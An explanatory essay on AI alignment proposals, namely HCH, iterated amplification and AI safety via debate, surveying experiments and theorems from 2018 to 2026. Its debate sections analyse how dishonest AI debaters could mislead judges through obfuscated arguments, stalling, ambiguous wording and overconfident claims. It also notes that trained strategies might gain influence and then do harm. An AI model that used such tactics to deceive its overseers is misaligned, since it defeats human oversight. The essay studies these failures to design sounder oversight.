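If there are finitely many policies and each one determines the next, the process must eventually reach a fixed point or enter a cycle. For example, ten yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 policies, so the process must repeat a policy within 1,024 rounds.

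Random answers make a fixed point possible. If the machine says yes with probability *q*, the contrary Hugh says yes with probability 1 − *q*, and the two are equal when *q* is one half. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) proves a general theorem of this kind about computer programs that can consult an oracle about the probable output of any program, including programs that consult the same oracle. Ordinarily this leads to contradictions, because a program can consult the oracle about its own output and then output something else. The theorem shows that the oracle can always answer consistently if it may answer some questions randomly.

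Repetition won't necessarily find the fixed point. If the first model says yes 90 percent of the time, the contrary Hugh makes the next one say yes 10 percent of the time, and the one after that goes back to 90. Training each model on an equal mixture of the previous model's answers and Hugh's would bring the rate of yes answers to 50 percent in one round. The rate would then stay there, but the answers would be no more informative than a coin toss.

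The theorem doesn't show that only one way of answering is consistent, either. Fallenstein and colleagues also proved that when such programs play a game against each other, each equilibrium corresponds to some consistent oracle. One oracle could therefore correspond to the two drivers on the narrow road keeping left, and another to them keeping right.

### An answer that makes its readers repeat it

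The commenter cousin_it also described a much worse kind of fixed point. HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. If every copy of Hugh reads this answer and repeats it, the policy reproduces itself and so satisfies the equation. In another example, the copies might all be irrationally certain that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. cousin_it asked whether a practical approximation to HCH would lead to the right fixed point.

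Christiano agreed that if chains of questions can go on forever, there may be many solutions even after someone has specified exactly who Hugh is. He said people have to do some work to rule out any bad ones, and he "wouldn't count on a method magically finding the answer".

If the questions keep shrinking until every chain of them ends, a brainwashing answer can't sustain itself from nothing, because some copy has to write it without having read it first. A copy might still stumble on such an answer, and a model that imitates Hugh imperfectly might produce one by mistake. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* suggests that developers can control how HCH behaves because it consists entirely of humans, whose behaviour they can control. Developers could then hope to prevent "memetic selection", in which answers spread because people tend to repeat them, whether or not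 they are right.

Even a unique fixed point without any brainwashing can give false answers. Suppose Hugh is Lord Kelvin. Every copy who is asked whether the Earth's interior is rigid says yes, without consulting anyone. Each subquestion is smaller than the question it came from, and training converges to the same answers from any starting point. But every copy shares Kelvin's mistake about the interior, so the answer about the Earth's age is wrong.

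### The 2018 experiments

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested whether iterated amplification would work in practice, using five small mathematical tasks with known answers. In one, a fixed rule shuffled 64 items, and the model had to work out where a given item would be after up to 63 shuffles. In another, it had to find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points joined by 128 one-way links. The other three were finding the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables, adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern, and finding which group a point belongs to.

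A short computer program took Hugh's place. To find where an item will be after 32 shuffles, the program asks the model where it will be after 16, then asks where an item starting from that position will be after another 16. The program can look up the effect of a single shuffle, so the chain of questions always ends.

Training involved several steps, which ran at the same time:

1. The program answered a sample of questions with the model's help, and the researchers recorded how it split each question and combined the replies.
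2. A second model learned to imitate the program, so that the researchers needed to run the program less often.
3. This imitator, together with the main model, answered many more questions.
4. The main model learned to give the same answers directly, without splitting the questions.

At first the main model answered randomly, so it was no help. The program could still answer the easiest questions alone, and once the model had learned those answers, the program could use them for slightly harder questions. The model never received the correct answers to the full questions. Even the decision to move on to larger puzzles depended only on whether the model could predict at least 85 percent of the answers the process itself generated.

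The model learned all five tasks, almost as quickly as a comparison model trained on correct answers. It needed about twice as much computation per question, but it consulted the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, while the comparison model needed tens of millions of correct examples. If a person had done the program's job, this would have saved them much work.

The network task shows that a subquestion doesn't always have to be simpler than the question it helps answer. To find the first step on the route from one point to another, the program sends the model that same question. It gets a second suggestion by either repeating the question or picking a neighbouring point at random, checks that both are possible steps, and keeps the one it rates as closer. Hugh can therefore safely ask the same question again, as long as he does something that tends to improve the answer. To make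 the process steadier, the researchers used an average of the model's recent versions instead of the latest one, and early trials suggested that this helped.

These experiments fairly tested whether the training can settle on correct answers when the method of splitting questions is sound. The method was sound because the researchers wrote it themselves for problems they understood completely. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their results didn't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (OpenAI, 2018) described the idea as in "very early stages" and said the team had not yet used a real person but planned to.

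### How small errors build up

In the shuffling task, accuracy was slightly lower on questions that needed more levels of splitting. We would expect this, since a correct answer at one level depends on several correct replies from the level below. The experiment went only about five levels deep.

Suppose Hugh splits his question in two, each copy does the same, and this continues for ten levels. The tree contains 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 copies. If each does their own part correctly 99.9 percent of the time, and the final answer is right only if all of them do, the chance that it is right is

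0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36.

With twenty levels there are 1,048,575 copies, and the chance of success is practically zero.

Repeating each step and comparing the results can recover most of this. If three copies do each step independently and Hugh takes the majority answer, a step goes wrong only when at least two of them make a mistake, which happens about three times in a million. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a stronger rule, which keeps collecting answers to a step until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single attempt is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong attempts give the same wrong answer, this rule picks the right one with probability

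*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

For steps that are each 99.9 percent reliable, the chance that the whole task succeeds is then:

| Method | 1,023 steps | 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per step | 36% | practically 0 |
| Majority of three | 99.7% | 4% |
| First answer to lead by three votes | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues tried this on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They used a fairly small language model, gave each call only one move to work out, and accepted a move only when it led by three votes. They also discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, because these often came from confused reasoning. The system made every move correctly. However, the researchers had supplied the strategy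 in the prompt, so the result shows only that the system could carry out a plan it was given.

Voting works only if the attempts don't tend to make the same mistake. If a copy is right 40 percent of the time on some step, and all the wrong attempts agree, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes reduces the chance of a right answer to 23 percent.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this problem in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of pieces have to swap places along a row. Most moves were easy for the models they tested, but the models got a few wrong more than half the time. With eleven pieces in each block, voting raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 14 to 76 percent. With twelve, the success rate with voting was only 16 percent, although that puzzle takes just 168 moves. Pushkin and Abbé also had the model work out several moves ahead whenever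 its attempts disagreed, so that it could detect moves that led to trouble later. This raised the success rate to 100 percent with eleven pieces and 56 percent with twelve.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and Bei, 2025) argues that calculations like 0.999¹⁰²³ are too pessimistic about language models. It claims that only a few of the choices a model makes in a long text are difficult, and that its mistakes on those vary enough between attempts for voting to correct many of them. The Tower of Hanoi result fits this view, but the hard moves in Checkers Jumping don't, because the model kept making the same mistakes on them.

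Repeated mistakes are a particular danger for HCH, because all the copies are the same person. Copies of Kelvin would all have agreed that the Earth was rigid. Different language models struggled with largely different moves in Checkers Jumping, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest combining several models. HCH could similarly use several people, ideally including someone like Perry.

### Tests of decomposition in 2025 and 2026

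Language models can now split tasks themselves. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model examines a long text, breaks the task into parts and calls copies of itself to work on them. The first split strongly affects the result, though the models often recover from a bad start. Showing the model examples of splitting improved its performance even when the examples were unrelated to the task. This is evidence that splitting questions is a skill, which the short programs of 2018 had built in.

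*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) adds a theoretical reason to let copies call further copies. The number of levels matters most. With no limit on it, a model can solve far harder problems than it can within a single line of reasoning, but a fixed number of levels gives no such advantage. More levels also mean that more errors can build up, but each copy passes back only its answer, so confused reasoning in one part doesn't distract the copies working on the others.

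Iterated amplification also trains a new model on the combined answers, which none of this work does. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) studies a process that includes this step. A model answers the simpler parts of a hard problem, combines its answers into a training example for the whole problem, trains on many such examples, and repeats the process on harder problems. Mistakes in the answers to the parts can carry over into the examples. More accurate combined answers aren't enough to keep the model improving, because the examples also have to cover the right range of problems. Christiano and colleagues noted a similar requirement in 2018, that the training questions must include all the sub-questions that come up along the way.

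Repeated training may also stop producing anything new. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) describes a model that trained repeatedly on its own solutions to string puzzles, using an exact test to check them. The model improved, but never beyond what the original model could do with enough attempts at each puzzle. This is only indirect evidence about iterated amplification, since the training didn't depend on people splitting up questions. But the model stayed within that limit even with a perfect checker, which Hugh would not have.

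Experiments with people have given mixed results. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many about whether an AI system was behaving safely or honestly. In one version, Google's Gemini split each question into parts, suggested answers to the parts it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. This is close to amplification, except that the model does most of the splitting.

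Panels of three people got 62.5 percent of the questions right without help and 64.5 percent with it. With help, their accuracy rose on the questions that Gemini got right when working alone, but fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent on the questions it got wrong. On one set of questions, the model had already answered 96 percent of the parts, so people were mostly reviewing its work. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish that the help caused the differences. If it did, a model trained on the combined answers would tend to keep its own mistakes.

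### One frozen moment of thought

The AI researcher Abram Demski has compared HCH with logical induction and found that HCH lacks a way to learn. Each copy is Hugh as he was at one moment, with the methods he knew then, so if he is bad at splitting up questions, all the copies are equally bad at it, however many take part. Letting HCH consult HCH doesn't help, since by definition the result is HCH again.

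Demski contrasts this with a version of logical induction in which each trader is a strategy for answering questions and may consult the market. As feedback comes in, the strategies that have done well gain influence. On each day the market is like an HCH, because it can consult its own answers when it answers questions, but it may use better methods on later days. For Hugh and HCH, nobody has proved anything like the self-trust theorem. Demski thinks this matters because Hugh's job is difficult, and nobody automatically knows the best way to approach every question.

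Christiano replied that there are two ways to get better at making predictions. HCH relies on deliberation, while logical induction relies on trial and error. Trial and error works eventually, but it rewards whatever scores well, which may not be what anyone wanted, and some of the successful strategies may have aims of their own. Such a strategy could answer well until it had gained influence and then use it to do harm, perhaps several times, before the long-run guarantees took effect. With deliberation, the aims come from the person who started it, and a careful enough person may be able to keep such strategies out. Christiano conceded, however, that nobody knows whether deliberation works.

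Demski answered that the line between deliberating and letting hypotheses compete isn't sharp, since people who weigh several hypotheses against the evidence are doing both. Demski also distinguished the logical induction algorithm, which does blindly try huge numbers of strategies, from the standard it meets, which is that no trader can exploit the prices. That standard could apply to a person's deliberation too.

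Christiano's warning is consistent with the theorems, which guarantee nothing about the prices on any particular day. A long-run guarantee helps little if one bad answer could do permanent damage. But Demski's criticism of HCH is also fair, and it applies to the 2018 experiments, where the program split questions in the same way throughout. Christiano and colleagues suggested that a sufficiently capable model could eventually help choose the sub-questions as well. Hugh could then ask his copies for a better method, though he would still have to recognise it as better.

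## 2018 to 2020: the claim that honesty is the equilibrium of debate

In iterated amplification, Hugh has to know which sub-questions to ask, whereas in debate an opponent who wants to win looks for them. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. One advantage they saw was that it might still work when the right sub-question is too hard for any person to find.

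### The rules

Alice and Bob's debate about the age of the Earth followed the basic rules. Each debater answers the question, and they take turns making a limited number of short statements before the judge picks a winner. Both debaters may give the same answer.

Because the game is zero-sum, each debater tries to win as often as possible. Developers would train a model by having it debate copies of itself, much as the program AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. After training, they could use the model's answers without running any debates, since the model would have learned to give answers it could defend.

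In AI debate, unlike in many debating competitions, no debater has to defend a false answer. Irving and colleagues hoped that in every equilibrium both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. Their hope depends on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If it is right, a debater who lies should expect to lose and will do better by giving the true answer. But if some lies are hard to refute, training will teach the debaters to tell those lies.

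"AI safety via debate" uses the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt ready to decide after any of these statements, so the debate should end only when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. Alice also can't switch to Hawaii mid-debate, because that would concede that Bali is better than Alaska.

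### One path through a tree of replies

The debaters follow one line of argument about Alaska and Bali instead of listing everything there is to say. To see why one line might be enough, suppose Alice can open a debate in two ways and Bob has two possible replies. The table shows who the judge would pick in each case.

| Alice's opening | Bob's reply 1 | Bob's reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Alice wins | Bob wins |
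| B | Alice wins | Alice wins |

Alice should choose opening B, because she then wins whatever Bob says. In symbols,

∃*x* ∀*y* H(*x*, *y*) = 1,

which means that there is an opening *x* such that, for every reply *y*, the judge H decides for Alice. If we changed the bottom right verdict to "Bob wins", the statement would be false, and Bob could beat either opening. The judge doesn't have to see the table to find out which is the case. If both debaters play as well as possible, the winner of a single exchange shows it.

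Longer debates add more layers of "there is a statement" and "for every reply". If debaters have ten options for each statement and the debate lasts 20 statements, there are 10²⁰ possible debates, and the judge reads only one.

Irving and colleagues made this precise by replacing the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time doesn't grow too fast as questions get longer. Alone, the program can settle only the questions it can work out itself. If one helper can give it evidence, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, a class called NP. If two debaters play their best and can make enough statements, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed an exponentially long time. One such problem is working out who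 would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both sides played perfectly.

For example, suppose Alice says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She then has to say how many are in each half of the range. There are four from 1 to 8 and two from 9 to 16, so to reach seven she has to lie about at least one half. She says four and three. Bob disputes the upper half, so she has to split her three between 9–12 and 13–16. She says one and two, and Bob disputes 13–16. She says one and one, and Bob disputes 15–16. Alice now has to say that 15 or 16 is prime, and the judge can see that neither is.

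The judge only had to add small numbers and check one or two of them. A hundred such splits would be enough for a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, which is far too many to check one by one. If Alice had given the right number at the start, Bob would have had no false half to dispute.

### What the debaters have to be able to do

Bob could win because he always knew which half Alice was lying about. The PSPACE result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can always find the flaw. It also assumes that the judge, though limited, never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

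Irving and colleagues also raise a doubt about debaters who are good but not perfect. No practical system can play optimally, so what matters is how debaters behave near the optimum. They hope that such debaters would sometimes miss arguments but wouldn't mislead the judge on purpose. They say this hope is "far from a solid argument", and that much depends on the judge's instructions, especially on how the judge weighs a better argument against pointing out a flaw.

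Small failings could matter a lot in the counting game. Suppose Bob identifies a false half 99 percent of the time, and the debate takes 100 splits. If he ever disputes a half that Alice has counted correctly, she can tell the truth from then on and win. He has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, chance of getting every split right, so her lie succeeds about 63 percent of the time. Alice would still do better to tell the truth, because a true count always wins. But if she doesn't know the true count, she would usually win by defending a guess in this way, and the judge would accept a wrong answer.

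### One value, which depends on the judge

In a finite zero-sum game, each player has the same expected result in every equilibrium, called the *value* of the game. Kovařík and Carey (2019) apply this to debate in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. Once both debaters have given their answers, the rest of the debate is a zero-sum game. If both play it optimally, each has a fixed chance of winning, which depends on what the judge finds convincing.

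Suppose a question has one true answer and one false one. If the debaters give different answers and both argue as well as possible, the judge picks the false answer 70 percent of the time. Alice's chances of winning are then:

| | Bob gives the true answer | Bob gives the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives the true answer | 50% | 30% |
| Alice gives the false answer | 70% | 50% |

Alice does better with the false answer whatever Bob does, and the same is true of Bob, so the only equilibrium is for both to give the false answer. If the judge picks the true answer 70 percent of the time, the only equilibrium is for both to give the true one. The value of the game is a 50 percent chance of winning in both cases, because the rules treat the debaters alike.

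The mathematics therefore guarantees that best play has a definite result, but not that the result is true. Truth affects the game only through the judge's reactions. The PSPACE theorem doesn't remove this dependence on the judge, because it lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem. Kovařík and Carey suggest treating the judge as a setting of the game rather than a player.

Irving and colleagues were aware that people tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe. If Alice opens with a popular falsehood, Bob may need to rebut it with premises that both debaters know to be true but the judge rejects. They suggested using a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, or teaching people to judge better. They thought some standard of judging would be good enough for debate to work, and that only experiments could show whether people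 meet it.

The experiment in "AI safety via debate" used a small neural network as the judge, trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few random pixels. Two debaters saw an image and each named a digit, one honestly and one falsely. They then took turns revealing single bright pixels to the judge. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4 percent of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9 percent of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 percent.

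These results depended on making the liar commit to one false digit in advance. When the liar could change the digit during the game, the honest debater won only 74.4 percent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four. Many of the successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the rules let debaters reveal only bright pixels. Revealing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright could have shown that a 5 was not an 8.

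### A fair judge who settles on the wrong answer

Kovařík and Carey's model, feature debate, is based on this experiment. A world consists of many separate facts, or features, and both debaters know all of them. The question is about some combination of features, and each answer is a number from 0 to 1. The debaters take turns revealing one feature each. They can't usefully lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly, but treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them. At the end, each debater loses points for the distance between their own answer and the judge's opinion, and gains points for the opponent's distance.

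Suppose the question is whether all three cables of a lift are sound. They are, and both debaters know it. The judge at first gives each cable an even chance of being sound, and so gives a probability of 1/8 that all three are. Each debater may reveal one fact.

A debater who wants the judge's probability to be high will reveal that one cable is sound, which raises it to 1/4. An opponent who wants it low can reveal the colour of the carpet, which leaves it unchanged. The judge ends at 1/4 whoever goes first. If Alice gives the true answer, 1, and Bob gives 1/4, the judge's final probability matches Bob's answer and differs from Alice's by 3/4. With best play, the only equilibrium is therefore for both debaters to answer 1/4, even though the true answer is 1.

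More time would help:

| Facts each debater may reveal | Judge's final probability that all three cables are sound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 |

Kovařík and Carey call a question unfair when one side needs many facts to prove its case and the other only has to avoid helping.

A shrewder judge might wonder why Bob was talking about the carpet. In the debates that Irving and colleagues had in mind, Alice could say that all three cables are sound and challenge Bob to name a broken one. He couldn't do so truthfully, and checking the one cable he named would settle the matter, even if there were a thousand. Feature debate leaves out such broad claims, which Kovařík and Carey say seem critical to the success of debate. The lift example therefore shows a problem with judges who only add up the facts they have seen, but it doesn't refute debate in general. Alice's challenge works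 only if Bob would know about a broken cable, though. If neither debater had inspected the cables, his failure to name a broken one would be only weak evidence that they are sound.

### When the truth has the advantage

In other feature debates, the judge's opinion never settles. Suppose the question is whether a machine has an odd number of faulty parts. The judge thinks each part is very unlikely to be faulty, but in fact all of them are. One debater reveals a faulty part, and the judge becomes almost certain that it is the only one and that the number is odd. The other debater then reveals a second, and the judge becomes almost certain that the number is even. The judge keeps switching answers with each new part revealed, and is confident every time. Irving and colleagues had said that debate isn't working if each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end, and that researchers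 can detect this by asking for the judge's opinion during the debate.

A dishonest debater can also stall by bringing up an alarming fact that the opponent has to spend a turn explaining away. If there are enough such facts, the debate may end before the honest debater can return to the main point.

Kovařík and Carey found several conditions under which best play leads to the truth or close to it, the simplest being enough time. If the answer depends on at most *N* features and each debater may reveal *N*, either can reveal everything relevant, so no wrong answer can win. If the answer depends on even one more feature, the error can be as large as possible.

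The debaters can also do well in less time if each fact is independent evidence, as the pros and cons of buying a used car roughly are. Suppose the judge starts with even odds that a car is a good buy. One fact in its favour multiplies those odds by 4, two others each double them, and the only fact against it divides them by 3. All the evidence together gives odds of 16 to 3, or 84 percent. If each debater reveals only their best fact, the odds are 4 to 3, or 57 percent. With up to two facts each, the probability is 73 percent, and with up to three it is 84 percent. The debate always has exactly one best answer, which is wrong only to the extent that one side has more unused evidence than the other. The "true answer" here is the probability that all the evidence supports, so a debate can reach it even if the car turns out to be a bad buy.

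Another favourable case is when some features are known to matter much less than others. Suppose that the first feature accounts for at most half of the possible variation in the answer, the second for at most a quarter, and so on, and that each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature. If *L* is the most that the answer can vary and each debater makes *N* arguments, the error is at most

*L* / 2^⌊√*N*⌋,

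where ⌊√*N*⌋ is the square root of *N* rounded down. With 25 arguments each, the error is at most 1/32 of *L*.

Researchers can't measure the error directly when they don't know the answer. Kovařík and Carey suggest changing the order in which the debaters speak. If this changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. But a debate can pass this test and still have a large error. In the lift debate, the order made no difference and the error was 3/4.

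### Trials with human debaters

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about short but tricky physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted non-expert judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time within ten minutes.

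The first debates were free exchanges of short messages. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them couldn't reliably find the right answer. The dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the conversation away from the weak parts of their case. The team therefore introduced rounds. In each round, both debaters support their positions with a few claims and object to each other's claims. They then choose one disputed objection as the only topic of the next round. The judge decides the whole debate on the last, narrowest disagreement.

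This made ambiguous language more of a problem. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub it is floating in overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the tub needn't overflow, because the escaped air no longer displaces any. If it means the ice and the air together, it doesn't displace more water. The debater could use the first meaning to defend the claim about displacement and the second to defend the conclusion that the tub overflows.

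The team's solution was *cross-examination*. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate and show the answers to the judge. The copy doesn't know what has happened since, so it can't adjust its meaning to suit the current dispute. If it answers that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the conclusion. If it answers that the term includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim about displacement. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can quote both. Developers can save copies of an AI system, but for human debaters the team suggested using a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate.

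In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP, which includes questions whose answers need exponentially long proofs. But Barnes and colleagues think that the game with cross-examination has no equilibrium. They compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose if they choose different moves. If a team follows a fixed rule, its opponents can predict its move and beat it, but if its members choose at random, they will usually fail to match. The theorem that zero-sum games have a value doesn't guarantee an equilibrium here, because it assumes that each side can coordinate all its own moves.

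The team also stopped asking judges whether claims were true and asked them to pick the better of two answers instead. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano explain that it is often unclear whether a statement counts as true or false, as with "The King of France is bald" when France has no king. Simply rewarding the winner also encouraged false confidence. If a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, a debater who puts it at 99.99 percent will look better than an honest debater 98 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities, so that reporting an honest probability earned the best score on average.

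### A flaw that neither debater can find

Barnes ran into a more serious problem while playing both sides in a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further. Barnes was sure that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, and Barnes couldn't find a flaw in the argument. Kelvin's opponents likewise rejected his estimate of the Earth's age but couldn't fault his calculation.

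Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. An obfuscated argument has a flaw that neither debater can find without checking an impractical number of steps, even though both may know that the conclusion is false. A debater can make such arguments on purpose to deceive the judge.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge. In 2020 mathematicians knew that it wasn't prime, but nobody knew its factors. Suppose Bob says that it is prime. If it isn't, it must have a factor between 2 and its square root. Bob splits this range in two at a point where the factor is equally likely to be on either side. He claims that there is no factor in the lower part and none in the upper part.

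Alice knows that one of these claims is false, but nobody knows enough about the factor to tell which one, so she can only guess. If she guesses wrong, everything Bob says from then on can be true. If she guesses right, he splits the range again, and she has to guess again. It would take about a thousand splits to reach a range small enough for the judge to check. After only 20, the chance that the range they are discussing still contains a factor is less than one in a million. The judge will almost certainly check a range without one and decide for Bob.

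Alice could argue for the right answer instead. A reliable test shows that the number isn't prime, and she can prove that the test works. But Bob can reply that her proof contains an error he can't locate. The two situations look alike to the judge, because in each one debater defends a long argument and the other insists that it must be wrong. Every step the judge checks in Alice's argument will be correct, but so will almost every step in Bob's.

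Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would work in practice, because Alice could explain that errors in her proof are easy to find while factors of large numbers aren't. They were more worried about physics. As far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments on every physics question they had studied, and nothing obvious distinguished these from honest ones.

They also describe a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater chooses a statement A that has an even chance of being true, then argues that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. One of these two claims must be false, but an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. Each claim can then be split in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

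One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this kind. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step, but they worried that an expert's suspicion may come from having seen many similar problems, which is hard to justify to a judge step by step. An expert can often be 90 percent sure of something without being able to write an argument that would make a beginner equally sure.

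The result greatly reduces what the PSPACE theorem seemed to offer. If the debaters have realistic computing power, Barnes and Christiano think that judges can essentially trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA. These are roughly the conclusions that have a proof short enough for the debaters to write out in full and for the judge to check, perhaps with some random sampling. For these, the debaters could simply write out the proof. Iterated amplification has a similar weakness, since a person may split a question into parts that the model can't answer, and nobody may be able to tell without checking the whole tree. (Researchers later designed new debate rules to deal with obfuscated arguments.)

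### When there is always another reply

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski tried to defend debate without assuming that people can split every question into parts they can check, and found a problem that would remain even if both debaters had unlimited computing power. Demski called a convincing explanation of what is wrong with an argument a *defeater*, and assumed that every bad argument has one. But people can be misled, so a good argument may also have a convincing but dishonest defeater. A debater who has run out of honest things to say could then keep arguing, in the hope of having the last word.

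Demski suggested changing the scores to discourage this. A debater who seems to refute the previous statement would gain one point, the opponent would lose two, and either could concede at any time. A debater who replied dishonestly and was then refuted would lose one point overall, so conceding would be better.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that this could make things worse. The first debater might open with a lie, and the second might concede for fear of losing points to another dishonest reply. Shah also argued that if every argument has a convincing rebuttal, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. The debaters see only that they can make statements and that every statement has a reply, so nothing in the game distinguishes honest play from dishonest play. If honest play is an equilibrium, there will also be an equilibrium in which the debaters are at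 least sometimes dishonest.

Shah answered by assuming that every line of argument ends before the debate does. The honest debater then eventually says something to which the dishonest debater has no convincing reply, and wins. Under this assumption, honesty is the only equilibrium, and the ordinary zero-sum rules are enough to produce it.

Demski accepted the criticism and added a note to the essay acknowledging that if a dishonest debater can argue forever, a human judge cannot distinguish an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. Still, Demski was reluctant to assume that a dishonest debater would eventually run out of convincing lies, since some string of words might persuade a person of almost anything. Demski preferred the weaker assumption that such lies exist but are harder to find during training than honest replies.

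Demski admitted that it would be difficult to become confident even of this. The claim is also no longer about equilibrium, because debaters at equilibrium would know all the convincing lies. If honesty wins only because convincing lies are hard to find, it may stop winning once debaters get better at finding them.

The two also found that they meant different things by a "correct" answer. Demski asked Shah to suppose that Plato ate fish two days before he met Socrates, and that no evidence of this survives. Shah agreed that a debate wouldn't produce the answer "fish". Shah wanted debate to produce the answer that people would be justified in believing after a long time to reflect, which in this case might be that nobody can tell. Irving and colleagues also wanted judges to reward debaters who admit ignorance and can show that it is justified. Shah later said that for most of the discussion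 "honest" had meant something narrower, an answer with supporting arguments that eventually have no defeaters. On either meaning, even a perfect debate wouldn't produce the true answer in Demski's example.

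## 2023 to 2026: debate rules under which honesty is proved to win

An obfuscated argument succeeds because the honest debater doesn't have enough computing power to find its flaw. The 2018 theorem avoided this problem by giving both debaters unlimited power. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers devised three new sets of rules and proved that the honest debater wins under each, even with realistic limits. Each proof works only for certain kinds of argument.

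All three proofs represent human judgment with a *human-judgment oracle*, a black box that answers yes or no to questions simple enough for a person to answer directly. In training, the judge consults the oracle by asking a real person, while the debaters consult it by predicting what a person would answer, which takes no human time. Good rules therefore let the debaters make many predictions but require the judge to ask very few questions.

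The black box is also a reason for having two debaters. A weak computer can check the work of a single powerful one, but the known methods need an exact mathematical description of the work, and nobody has one for human judgement. The main theorems behind these methods are false for computations that consult a black box. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids this problem by making two debaters compete.

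### Writing out the whole argument

The simplest version of their rules has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of the reasoning that leads to her answer.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier lines it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those lines. If the step is correct, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does.

If Alice's reasoning is correct, there is no wrong step for Bob to point out. If her answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by redoing the reasoning. For an argument of *T* steps, each debater's work grows only slightly faster than *T*, and the judge consults the oracle at most once. The rules are called "doubly efficient" because they limit the work of both the debaters and the judge. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

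They also stop the trick with RSA-2048. A liar who says that this number is prime because nothing smaller divides it would have to write a line for each possible divisor, and there are more than 10³⁰⁰ of them. An honest debater can't use an argument that long either. The rules cover only conclusions that a person could check by reading the whole argument, given enough time.

People also disagree about simple questions. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of whether caffeine helps students learn that leaves out any clearly flawed study. For each study, Alice has to give the probability that a person would call it clearly flawed. If she says 75 percent and Bob objects, the judge asks a number of people, and Alice wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to 75 percent. If Bob doesn't object, a random draw leaves the study out with 75 percent probability. Each debater supplies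 part of the random number, so neither can rig the draw.

Small errors in these probabilities can add up, as they do in iterated amplification. If a person must approve all 1,000 clauses of a contract, lowering the chance of approval for each clause from 100 to 99.9 percent lowers the chance for the whole contract to 37 percent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this effect with a number *K*. If no single judgement's probability changes by more than some small amount, the final answer's probability changes by at most *K* times that amount. In the contract example, *K* is at least 632.

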